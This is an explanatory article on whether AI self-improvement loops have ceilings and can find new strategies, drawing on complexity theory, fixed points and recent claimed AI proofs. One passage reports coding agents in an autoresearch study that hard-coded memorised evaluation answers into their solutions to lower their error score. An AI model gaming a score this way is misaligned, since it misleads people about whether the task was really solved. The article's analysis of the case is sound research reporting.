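# Whether AI Self-Improvement of Reasoning Has a Ceiling, and Whether the Strategies It Finds Are New

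## What a reasoning strategy is and how a system improves its own

In AI self-improvement of reasoning, an AI system searches for better ways of working on problems and adopts the ones that score well, with little or no human help between rounds. Most such systems today are built on a large language model, a program that has learned to predict how a text continues. The system can search by training the model further or by changing the instructions, code and notes around it. Researchers disagree about whether the search must reach a ceiling, and about whether the methods it finds can be new or only rearrange what the system already had.

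The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a process self-improvement. The process must run without continuous human supervision, and each round must build on earlier ones, so revising one answer once does not count. The definition allows outside help from an automatic grader or a teacher model, so a system can count as self-improving even though much of what it learns may come from the grader.

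### Strategies, answers and facts

A reasoning strategy is a reusable procedure for working on problems, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result before giving it. For example, one strategy for summing the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is to add them term by term, which takes 99 additions. Another is to pair numbers from the two ends (1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on), which gives 50 pairs that each sum to 101, for a total of 50 × 101 = 5,050. Both strategies give the same answer, so an observer cannot tell from the answer alone which one was used. Pairing saves more work on larger problems. Summing to a million term by term takes 999,999 additions, while pairing still takes only one addition, one halving and one multiplication.

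Legend credits the pairing trick to the schoolboy Carl Friedrich Gauss. American Scientist's *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (2006), by Brian Hayes, traces the tale to a memorial volume of 1856 that mentions neither the numbers 1 to 100 nor the pairing. Hayes also lists other ways to get 5,050. One is to write the series twice, once backwards, add the two rows to get 100 pairs that each sum to 101, and halve the total. Another is to multiply the average, 50½, by 100. The formulas are equivalent, but the reasoning differs. It isn't obvious whether these are three strategies or one strategy written three ways, and the same problem will make it hard to say when a strategy is new.

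*When is working memory important for arithmetic?* describes three ways to solve 5 + 7. A person can recall that the answer is 12, break the sum into 5 + 5 and then 10 + 2, or count on seven from five. Psychologists call all three strategies, but for studying self-improvement it is more useful to treat the remembered 12 as a fact, because it helps with only one sum, whereas counting on helps with any. Computing power is also distinct from strategy. A computer that adds the numbers one by one finishes long before a pupil working by hand, but its strategy is no better than the slowest pupil's. Whether one strategy is better than another also depends on the time or effort being counted. Hayes suggests that for a student with a computer the plain method may be best, since the clever program takes just as long to write and test.

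A meta-strategy is a procedure for finding, choosing or improving strategies. One example is "Before calculating, look for terms that balance one another, and group them," which would lead a solver to the pairing trick. The same advice works on 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, where grouping gives fifty pairs worth −1 each.

Choosing a strategy is easier than forming one. In *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection*, Taillan, Ardiale and colleagues (2015) asked people to estimate products such as 54 × 78 by rounding both numbers up, to 60 × 80, or both down, to 50 × 70. Participants sometimes chose the method and sometimes followed an instruction. Brain scans of 18 of them showed more activity in parts of the frontal lobe when they had to choose. This is modest evidence, from a small sample, that selecting a strategy is separate from carrying it out.

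*Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder, 2024) examines how people form planning strategies. Participants guided a spider through a maze of hidden rewards and lost points each time they uncovered one, 1 point near the start, 3 in the middle and 30 at the far end. The best plan was unusual enough that participants were unlikely to know it beforehand. It was to uncover rewards near the start until the single promising branch was found, then uncover exactly one of the two spots at its far end. One spot held +50 and the other −50, so uncovering either revealed both. Among 349 people, the share who followed this plan rose from 0.79% on the first trial to 28.57% on the 120th.

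He and Lieder then asked which learning mechanism best explained each person's clicks. A model that learns only which of 79 ready-made strategies to use was the best explanation for fewer than 1% of participants. Models that adjust the weights on dozens of small features of a plan were the best for about 61%. However, the model could discover the winning plan only because the researchers had first extended an existing set of features to express it. This makes it less clear how much of the discovery was the model's own, and one can raise the same doubt about much of what AI systems "discover".

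### Propose, judge, keep

In an improvement loop, the system proposes a change, something judges it, and the system keeps or discards it. The loop then repeats from the resulting version. *Rehearse* (2026) describes the basic version in machine learning research, in which an agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) modifies some training code, runs the training job and keeps the modification if the measured result improves.

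*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rules its agents followed. The task was to identify the Quran verses in an error-ridden speech transcript and split the transcript by verse. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each made three runs from the same blank solution. In each run, the agent had to try one idea per experiment, keep it only if the score improved, and otherwise restore the previous version. It also had to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. It stopped when the budget ran out or after about 15 experiments without improvement.

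All six runs independently arrived at the same general algorithm, which standardises the spelling, finds short matching fragments to serve as anchors, then aligns the rest. On the error score, where lower is better and the blank solution gets 2.0, Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007. Most of that gap came from the 19 to 41 verse identifiers typed directly into the code of the Codex solutions, which were largely memorised answers to individual rows of the evaluation data. In a second study, the researchers added test rows outside the score that the agents were improving, and tightened the set-up in three other ways. The memorising and the score gap both disappeared. Codex's general method did slightly better on the held-out rows, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121 for finding and splitting verses. Because four things changed at once, it is unclear which one stopped the memorising.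 Together, the studies show how much depends on the judging step, since the same three-step loop can accumulate answers or strategies, and its own score may not distinguish them.

### Where a strategy is stored

A self-improvement loop has to store its gains in one of four main places: the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts; the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it starts work; the harness, which is everything around the model (prompts, tools, memory and control code); or a library of written skills. The library is strictly part of the harness, but it behaves differently enough to list separately.

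Written strategies can be very short. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) used a loop to revise a coding agent's instruction file, which shrank from 107 lines to 20. The remaining instructions amount to three steps: fix the bug, look up the related tests in a list, and run them and repair whatever fails. They report that this cut alone raised the share of software issues the agent resolved from 12% to 50%. That figure is an illustration at best, because the loop ran on ten issues and one pass over ten cannot produce a score of 12%.

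*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the harness matters, because it changed one component at a time and kept the model's weights fixed. The baseline harness discarded the oldest attempts once its memory was full. A variant that kept a short digest of every attempt, and let the agent reopen any attempt in full, beat the baseline with all three models on both benchmarks, by up to 19.2%. The agent also wrote down lessons after each attempt, and deleting lessons that had gone unused for five rounds improved results by 4.1% on average. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, used six or seven lessons per attempt, while the strongest, gpt-6-sol, used about one every two attempts. Perhaps the strongest model's weights already contained most of the information in the lessons, though the counts alone are not enough to establish that.

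The rule for deciding which strategies to keep is sometimes written in plain English. *PILOT in the Loop* (2026) gives its agents a standing instruction to save their approach to each demanding task as a skill, and to revise an existing skill only when they judge that the latest run produced a better or more reliable approach.

Strategies can move between these places. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes SKILL0, a method that accumulates skills in the harness and then trains them into the model's weights. *BaseRSI* (2026) also writes each accepted improvement into the weights of the model that proposed it. Some agents even rewrite the code that runs them.

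### Training against a checker

Changing the weights is the older and more demanding method. A base model is a language model that has finished its initial training on text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the form most relevant here. The model produces several answers to a question, and a verifier, which is whatever judges an answer or a change, marks each one. *ReSyn* (2026) uses 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Training then shifts the weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely. This is the same process of propose, judge and keep, with the improvements stored in the weights.

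The reward depends only on the final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an introductory book on such training, says this is attractive because people often cannot demonstrate how to reach a solution, but a program can check the answer. The model has to find the method by trial and error. Programs can be fooled too, although the book contrasts them with a neural network "that can be fooled". The scorer in the Quran experiment was a fixed program that the agents could not edit, but it still accepted memorised answers.

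Base models differ in the reasoning strategies they use before reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) looked for four strategies: checking one's work, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and reasoning backwards from the goal. A base model from the Qwen family already showed them, particularly checking and backtracking, while one from the Llama family did not. The paper offers this difference as part of the reason why some models improve under reinforcement learning and others stall. Researchers disagree about whether the training ever creates a strategy or only makes a rare one common, and the answer depends on what a model can already do, if only very occasionally, before that training.

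### Rare successes and pass@k

A system can also get more out of fixed weights by spending more computation while it answers, on longer reasoning or on more attempts. This is test-time compute. The simplest use is to try k times and let a verifier pick out a success, and the standard measure of it is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves the problem. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

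pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose p is 0.0001, or one success in ten thousand tries on average. A hundred attempts have about a 1% chance of at least one success, a thousand have about 9.5%, and ten thousand have about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The last figure is below 100% because some batches of ten thousand contain several successes and others contain none. Reaching 99% takes about 46,000 attempts. If p is exactly zero, no number of attempts will produce a success.

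The difference between a tiny p and a zero p therefore matters, but it is hard to observe. A model with p = 0.0001 has about a 37% chance of failing ten thousand times in a row, and those failures look the same as those of a model that cannot solve the problem. Even for moderate values of p, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that estimating p from a sample and putting it into the formula gives a biased result. They instead draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible selections of k attempts that include a success. For a set of problems, each with its own p, pass@k is the average across the problems, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out.

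Pass@k also assumes a perfect judge of which attempts are correct. The early code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of their programming problems with one attempt. It solved 77.5% with a hundred attempts per problem when the researchers used the tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (roughly, per word), the figure was 44.5%, because this method often missed correct solutions that the model had produced.

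The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Attempts in an improvement loop are dependent by design, since each one starts from what earlier ones found. The loop should do better than the formula predicts if it learns from its failures, but it can do worse if it keeps returning to the same bad idea.

### The two questions

The ceiling question is whether a given loop, with given resources, must stop improving. The novelty question is whether any strategy the loop keeps is new, or whether every one only combines parts the system already had in a way it had not used before.

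The answers to these questions affect forecasts of AI progress. Yang and colleagues envision people starting the system and the model then improving itself, possibly past human level. If such loops stall after a few rounds, progress will still depend on people to supply new methods, data and machines, and forecasters can reason from how fast people have supplied them before. If the loops keep finding methods that improve the next round of search, the historical pace may be a poor guide. Novelty also matters because developers can at least study the parts of a system that only rearranges known ones, even if the results still surprise them.

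The word "stop" covers several things that are easy to confuse:

- A ceiling is a level of performance that no continuation of a stated process can exceed, given stated resources.
- A fixed point is a state that the loop maps to itself, so that further rounds change nothing, even if a different loop could do better from there.
- A plateau is an observed stretch without measurable gain, whatever the cause.
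- Diminishing returns means that each further unit of search yields a smaller gain than the last, and this can happen with or without a ceiling.

We can directly observe only the plateau. Askarbekuly and colleagues' rule of stopping after about 15 failed experiments is a response to a plateau, and it does not show whether the next idea would have worked.

Whether a system's self-improvement has a ceiling is a separate question from whether its strategies are new. A system that only recombines what it already has does not necessarily run out of improvements soon. Consider a theorem prover that only chains together a handful of proof techniques. There are finitely many chains of any given length but infinitely many theorems to prove, so given enough time and memory, the prover can keep using longer chains to prove theorems that shorter ones could not reach. A new strategy can also face a ceiling.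 Someone might invent a wholly original way of playing noughts and crosses, but it would still do no better than a draw against a competent opponent.

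## Ceilings set by computation

Anyone can confirm the ceiling in noughts and crosses by working through every possible game. Few problems are small enough to check this way, so proving a ceiling usually means ruling out strategies that nobody has thought of. Mathematicians have done this for some problems, but each proof applies to a particular problem, kind of machine and resource, such as time or the number of comparisons. "The best possible strategy" has no definite meaning until all three are specified.

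### Sorting and matrix multiplication

No method of sorting five items by comparing two at a time can guarantee the correct order in fewer than seven comparisons, and a known method reaches this ceiling. Five items can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so six comparisons can produce at most 2^6 = 64 sequences of outcomes. At least two orders would then share a sequence, and the method would treat them alike and get one of them wrong. Seven comparisons allow 2^7 = 128 sequences, which is enough for each order to have its own.

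The method that sorts five items in seven comparisons first compares A with B and C with D, then compares the larger items of the two pairs. If the results are A < B < D and C < D, it next places E among A, B and D by comparing it with B and then with either A or D, for a total of five comparisons. Besides C, at most three items are now below D, and they are already in order, so two more comparisons are enough to place C among them. Comparing every pair would take ten comparisons, so an improvement loop could save at most three of those ten.

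This ceiling depends on which operations the machine can perform and which ones are counted. A computer can sort whole numbers between 1 and 100 without comparing them, by dropping each into a numbered slot and reading the slots in order. The counting argument also does not always give the true minimum. For 12 items it gives 29 comparisons, but Mark Wells found in 1965, by an exhaustive computer search, that 30 are needed.

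*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms for one problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform what people could use them for. The half that barely improved can't be read as the share that has reached a proven bound, because sorting improved a great deal before it got close to its bound, and other families may have gone decades without improving while a better method remained undiscovered.

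Matrix multiplication shows that an apparent standstill need not be a limit. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two n × n grids takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is below 2.81, and by 2025 refinements of a technique called the laser method had lowered the upper bound to 2.371339. After that, researchers were competing over the fourth decimal place. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the bound to 2.371177 in August, and in October *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered it by about another 0.00002.

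In early October OpenAI published a proof, produced by one of its models, that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof starts from the multiplication of polynomials and does not use the laser method. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) turns it into an explicit algorithm, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound with different tools. The earlier plateau, where the bounds seemed to be approaching their limit, was therefore due to the technique being used. Judging by the exponents alone, the drop from 2.371177 to 2.25 reduces the number of operations for matrices with a million rows by a factor of about 5.3. The result has no practical benefit yet, because OpenAI's argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size", as *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes.

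On 24 November OpenAI went further and posted a 111-page preprint claiming that no method can beat 9/4. If that is right, 9/4 is a ceiling. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) summarises the proof, which is by contradiction. A method that beat 9/4 could be used to compress the networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, again and again, until they were smaller than the minimum size established by a separate result.

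OpenAI backs the claim with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. In December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), a preprint from the little-known group Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through two checking programs without error, but the preprint is still unrefereed. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun says the exponent is 2, contradicting OpenAI's result. The Lean proof makes OpenAI's claim more credible than Sun's, but until specialists have worked through it, the cautious statement is that ω lies between 2 and 2.25.

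The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson found the lower bound more surprising than the number. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he writes that he never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the central open problem of his field. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers found a second, still unconfirmed, bound in the same preprint. It concerns the number of logic gates a circuit needs to detect duplicates in a list, and it grows slightly faster than the length of the list. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to the length, which is hardly more than a circuit needs to read the input. Lower bounds are generally very hard to prove, so the shortage of proven ceilings is weak evidence that no ceilings exist.

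### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines a ceiling for a reasoning system that faces many problems and takes time to think. For a given machine, environment and measure of success, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that fits on the machine has a higher expected score. The score already accounts for thinking time because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. In one of the paper's examples, a mail-sorting machine gains nothing from a slow, accurate reading of a postcode if the letter has already gone past.

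The argument that such a ceiling exists is short:

1. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.
2. In a fixed environment, each program has a definite expected score.
3. Any finite set of scores has a highest member.
4. So no sequence of changes to the program, including changes that it makes to itself, can raise the score above that member.

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. One kilobyte of memory can hold 2^8,192 different programs, or about 10^2,466, which is too many to search for the best one. Current systems are clearly some way below their own ceilings. Tam and colleagues, for instance, got better results from unchanged models by improving the harness's memory. The argument also assumes that the machine and the environment stay fixed, but an improving system might change either. A system that earns money can rent more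 machines, and then a higher ceiling applies.

Exact optimality is hard to establish, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine. An optimal program for a large class of problems has existed since 1973 under a related standard that also ignores constant factors.

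### Optimal up to a constant

Leonid Levin's universal search applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs every possible program at once, gives a program of L bits about 1/2^L of the running time, and checks each output. If a program of L bits produces a correct answer in t steps, including the check, universal search needs at most about 2^L × t steps. The factor 2^L doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so no program can be faster than universal search by more than a constant factor.

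The difficulty with universal search is its constant factor, which can double with each extra bit in the best program. If the best program for a task is 40 bits long and takes a millionth of a second, universal search may need 2^40 times as long, or about 13 days. If the program is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, the factor is about 10^301 and the search takes around 10^295 seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

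Marcus Hutter removed the need for a quick check in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His algorithm searches through mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the task within a stated time, and it spends most of its effort running the program with the best guarantee so far. If some program has a provable time limit t(x) on input x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

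5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to compute t(x)) + c,

where c and d do not depend on x. A factor of five sounds excellent. But c grows exponentially with the length of the proof that the algorithm has to find, so a proof of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, makes c at least 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010 steps.

Levin's and Hutter's theorems show that a program within a constant factor of the best already exists, but the constant can be so large that nearly all the improvement that matters in practice would come from reducing it. Training a language model is one way to do this. Universal search spends 1/10^301 of its time on any particular 1,000-bit program. A model that writes the same program once in ten thousand attempts reduces the factor from 10^301 to 10^4, and further training might reduce it to 10. Neither theorem limits how far this reduction can go.

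### No free lunch

Another set of theorems might seem to rule out such gains. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered methods that search a finite set of options for one with a good score and never try the same option twice. They proved that, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the options, any two such methods do equally well after the same number of tries.

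For example, suppose three options, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. A search method can try two of them and succeeds if it finds a 1. Whichever two it picks, both score 0 in two of the eight assignments, so every method succeeds in six. Using the first score to choose the second option doesn't help, because across all eight assignments, one option's score gives no information about the others.

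The argument for a ceiling extends this to self-improvement. Because a meta-strategy is itself a search method, and no search method beats any other on average, no meta-strategy can beat blind trial in general. The argument is weak because this average gives every assignment equal weight. Suppose instead that B always has the same score as at least one of its neighbours. That excludes 0-1-0 and 1-0-1 and leaves six assignments. Trying A and C now succeeds in five of the six, while trying A and B succeeds in only four, so even a very slight regularity can make one strategy better than another.

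Real problems have far more regularity than the typical problem covered by the No Free Lunch theorem. With 100 yes-or-no choices there are 2^100 options, and a typical assignment of scores to them can't be described more briefly than by listing all 2^100 scores. Any problem that a person can state on a page is therefore an extreme exception. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (2001) that the theorem holds for a narrower set of problems exactly when shuffling the scores among the options always yields another problem in the set. Shuffling the scores of chess moves or protein designs produces nonsense, so the theorem doesn't apply to those problems.

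The theorem does not cover every form of training either. Wolpert and Macready (2005), in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, found that it does not hold for self-play in which players compete to produce a champion. There, some methods do better than others even when averaged over all possible games. The theorem is still a useful warning that a strategy's advantage always comes from how well it fits the problems it is used on. A system that has improved on one kind of problem may be no better, or even worse, on a kind with a different structure.

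### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems have no best program, although the arguments so far assume that one exists. Manuel Blum proved this in *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions* (1967). For any computable speedup, such as from T steps to log₂ T, his theorem guarantees a yes-or-no problem about whole numbers on which every program can be beaten by that much. If one program takes T(n) steps on input n, another takes at most log₂ T(n) on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, and so on forever. On a large enough input where the first program needs 2^1,000 steps, the second needs at most 1,000 and the third at most about ten.

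On any single input, the improvement has to stop, since a program can't take less than one step. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only requires each faster program to be faster on all but finitely many inputs. Each faster program may have a longer list of exceptions, so the improvement is endless only if the inputs keep getting larger.

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary reasoning tasks are like Blum's problem, which he built specially by going through all possible programs and choosing answers that contradict the ones that finish too soon. If they were like it, an improvement loop could keep getting faster without limit. The faster programs are also hard to find. Blum proved in *On Effective Procedures for Speeding Up Algorithms* (1971) that no mechanical procedure can turn any given program for a function into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many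 inputs, just as no general method can judge every change that a system might make to itself. He also found that for a large class of functions a procedure can always produce a program that is faster on infinitely many inputs, which leaves some room for a loop to improve in places.

Levin's result further limits where Blum's speedup theorem applies. If answers are quick to check, universal search is at most a constant factor slower than any other algorithm, so a speedup like Blum's is impossible. Training against a checker relies on problems of this kind. Bounded optimality also rules out endless speedup, because a fixed machine has finitely many programs and therefore a best one.

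Improvement can also continue forever below a ceiling. *On the Asymptotic Complexity of Matrix Multiplication* (Coppersmith and Winograd, 1982) proves that for every method that, like Strassen's, applies one fixed identity repeatedly, there is another with a lower exponent. The exponents approach ω but never reach it, so a search through these methods would never come to a fixed point, even though it has a definite limit.

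### A limit that was only a conjecture

Computer scientists rely on many limits that they have not proved but believe because long effort has failed to beat them. Hash tables, for example, store data so that a program can find it quickly, and a 1985 paper led people to presume a limit on their speed. Under that limit, finding a free slot in a table that is 99% full would mean checking around 100 positions in the worst case. Quanta Magazine's *Undergraduate Upends a 40-Year-Old Data Science Conjecture* (2025) recounts that Andrew Krapivin, an undergraduate, designed a faster table while tinkering with another problem, and did not know he had overturned the conjecture until a collaborator told him.

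The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a much more important limit of this kind. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable meets many conditions of the form "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With n variables there are 2^n choices. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* overstates this as having to try nearly every combination. The hypothesis allows large savings, say from 2^n to 2^(0.3n), provided the exponent stays proportional to n.

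On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof by one of its models. The model's algorithm, which also counts the solutions, runs in time

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, which contradicts the hypothesis. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and still 0.31 when n is 2^1,024.

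OpenAI dates the proof to 16 October and its Lean check to the following day. Anthropic published its own disproof within hours of the announcement. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic's model had arrived at a nearly identical proof on the same date. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis, to examine the work. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification.

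A Lean check does not show that the code matches the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the code and the paper for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result seem to contain different proofs. For ETH, specialists have helped to close this gap by writing their own versions of the proof. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), points to two simplified proofs that appeared within days. He had not verified the original, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas behind its constructions are their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively. Some papers from November, including *Monotone Local Search with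 Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), still call the refutation a claim, but with this many separate proofs it is very probably correct.

Anthropic's algorithm brings no practical gain. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that an improved version overtakes the best older algorithms only once formulas have about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. This is a single-author preprint written with Claude, but even a gross error would hardly matter, because the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow notes that the algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

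Researchers had used ETH to derive hundreds of other limits, and most of those survive in slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is also a conjecture. Under it, no algorithm can solve formulas of length L in time 2^(L^0.99), or with any other fixed power below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict this. For example, ETH had ruled out finding a closed tour through every point of a planar network in any time of the form 2^o(√n), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49).

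### How much this matters to a forecast

If the recent proofs hold, experts have misjudged limits in both directions. Most believed ETH, which would be false, and many expected ω to be 2, which would have left more room for improvement than there is. A forecaster should therefore put little weight on a limit that rests only on expert opinion, and should not count on further gains just because no limit is known.

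The proven ceilings matter for narrow components. A self-improvement loop can make comparison sorting only slightly faster, so a forecast that assumed a tenfold speedup there would be wrong. The ceilings matter much less for whole systems, which can often change the task. Engineers have solved industrial formulas with millions of variables despite the worst-case bounds on 3-SAT, because those formulas are far from the worst case. A system can also accept an approximate answer when an exact one would take too much computation.

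Predicting that computational limits will halt AI progress at some level requires knowing the task, the resources, the best possible performance and how far present systems fall short of it. All four are known for sorting five items, but nobody has a useful figure for the best possible performance at proving theorems or designing experiments. Bounded optimality guarantees that each machine has a best possible performance, but it could be slightly or enormously above that of today's systems. None of these theorems is a reason to expect a halt in the next few years.

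## When an improvement loop reaches a fixed point

An improvement loop can stop far below any limit set by computation, simply because it has reached a state that it no longer changes. Let x be the state that the loop acts on, such as a set of weights or a prompt, and let T be the update rule, which covers everything the loop does in one round. A fixed point is a state x for which

T(x) = x.

### Settling, cycling and drifting

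Suppose a system takes a test marked out of 100, and each round of self-improvement halves the distance between its score s and 80. The rule is T(s) = 40 + s/2. A system that starts at 0 moves to 40, 60, 70 and 75, while one that starts at 100 falls to 90, 85 and 82.5. Both approach 80, the only score the rule does not change. This rule is a contraction, meaning that each round shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor, here one half. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly leads toward that point from any start, provided the space of states has no gaps. The second system started with a perfect score, so the fixed point here is not a ceiling on what is possible.

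Other rules never settle. The rule T(s) = 100 − s has a fixed point at 50, but a loop that starts anywhere else alternates between two values forever, such as 30 and 70. The rule T(s) = s + 1 has no fixed point, and its values grow without limit. With T(x) = 4x(1 − x), a loop that starts from almost any number between 0 and 1 stays in that range but never settles or repeats.

A real machine has finitely many states, so a loop with no outside input or true randomness must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle. If the loop keeps a change only when an exact, unchanging score goes up, it can't return to an earlier version, so it must end at a fixed point. But real scores are noisy, so a loop can accept a worse version by chance and end up cycling through versions it has already tried.

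The quality of a fixed point depends partly on which changes the loop can propose. For example, a loop meant to sum the numbers from 1 to 100 in fewer steps might only be able to reorder the additions. Every order takes 99 additions, so the loop is at a fixed point before it starts. The pairing trick takes three operations, but no reordering leads to it.

### The compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into machine code that a processor can run. An optimising compiler also makes the machine code faster, for instance by having the program do a repeated calculation only once. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code and can run faster as a result, but repeating this does not produce an endless series of gains.

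An optimising compiler gets faster only the first time it compiles its own source code. Let S be the source code of a new optimising compiler, and suppose an old, plain compiler translates S into a program C1. C1 optimises the programs it compiles, but it runs slowly because the old compiler didn't optimise it. C1 then compiles S into C2, which does the same job as C1 in, say, half the time. Next, C2 compiles S into C3. C1 and C2 are both compiled from S, so they produce the same output from the same input, and C3 is therefore identical to C2. If T(C) is the program that compiler C produces from S, then T(C2) = C2, which makes C2 a fixed point of T.

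The argument assumes that the compilers work correctly and that their output depends only on their input. The standard build of GCC, a widely used compiler, tests this by compiling GCC three times and comparing the second and third results. A difference suggests a bug.

The gains stop because C2 is faster than C1 but produces the same output. Self-application keeps producing gains only if each gain changes the output of the next round. Suppose the compiler spends a fixed hour searching for optimisations, so a faster compiler can try more of them. Suppose also that the basic optimisations double a program's speed, and each doubling of the number tried adds another 10%. The later compilers then run at 2, 2.2, 2.229 and 2.233 times the speed of C1, approaching about 2.234. Each compiler improves the next, but the loop still converges after a small extra gain. If each doubling of the number tried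 doubled the program's speed instead, the speeds would be 2, 4, 8 and so on, with no fixed point in this idealised model.

Unlike the compiler, a reasoning system may be able to rewrite S itself, adding optimisations that nobody had written into it. To avoid ending up like the compiler, the system must turn better reasoning into better proposals or better judgement of them, and the returns must not shrink as fast as in the 10% example. A system that only runs its existing strategies faster meets neither condition.

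### Optimal, self-consistent and degenerate fixed points

Some loops stop at the best possible state. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A policy specifies a move for every pile size. Policy iteration starts from any policy, works out who would win from each pile if both players followed it, and replaces each losing move with a winning one where one exists. It then repeats this with the new policy. Once the policy is right for all smaller piles, one more round makes it right for the next size up, so a pile of ten needs at most ten rounds. The fixed point is perfect play, which means leaving a multiple of three whenever possible. It is optimal because the method checks every move in every position and evaluates each one exactly. Neither exhaustive checking nor exact evaluation is practical for chess,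 let alone for reasoning in general.

More often, a fixed point is only self-consistent, meaning that it meets the system's own standards and every alternative the system can generate fails them. For example, a system that writes and judges proofs might mark any unfamiliar kind of step as an error. It would then reject a better method that used such steps and keep giving its existing methods top marks.

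A loop can also reach a degenerate fixed point, where it has lost the variety it needs to change. If a system trains only on its own sampled answers, it may lose rare answers by chance, and once it gives a single answer every time, further training on that answer changes nothing. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, compare model collapse, in which models trained on model-generated data get worse, to approaching such a point.

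### Deciding how to decide

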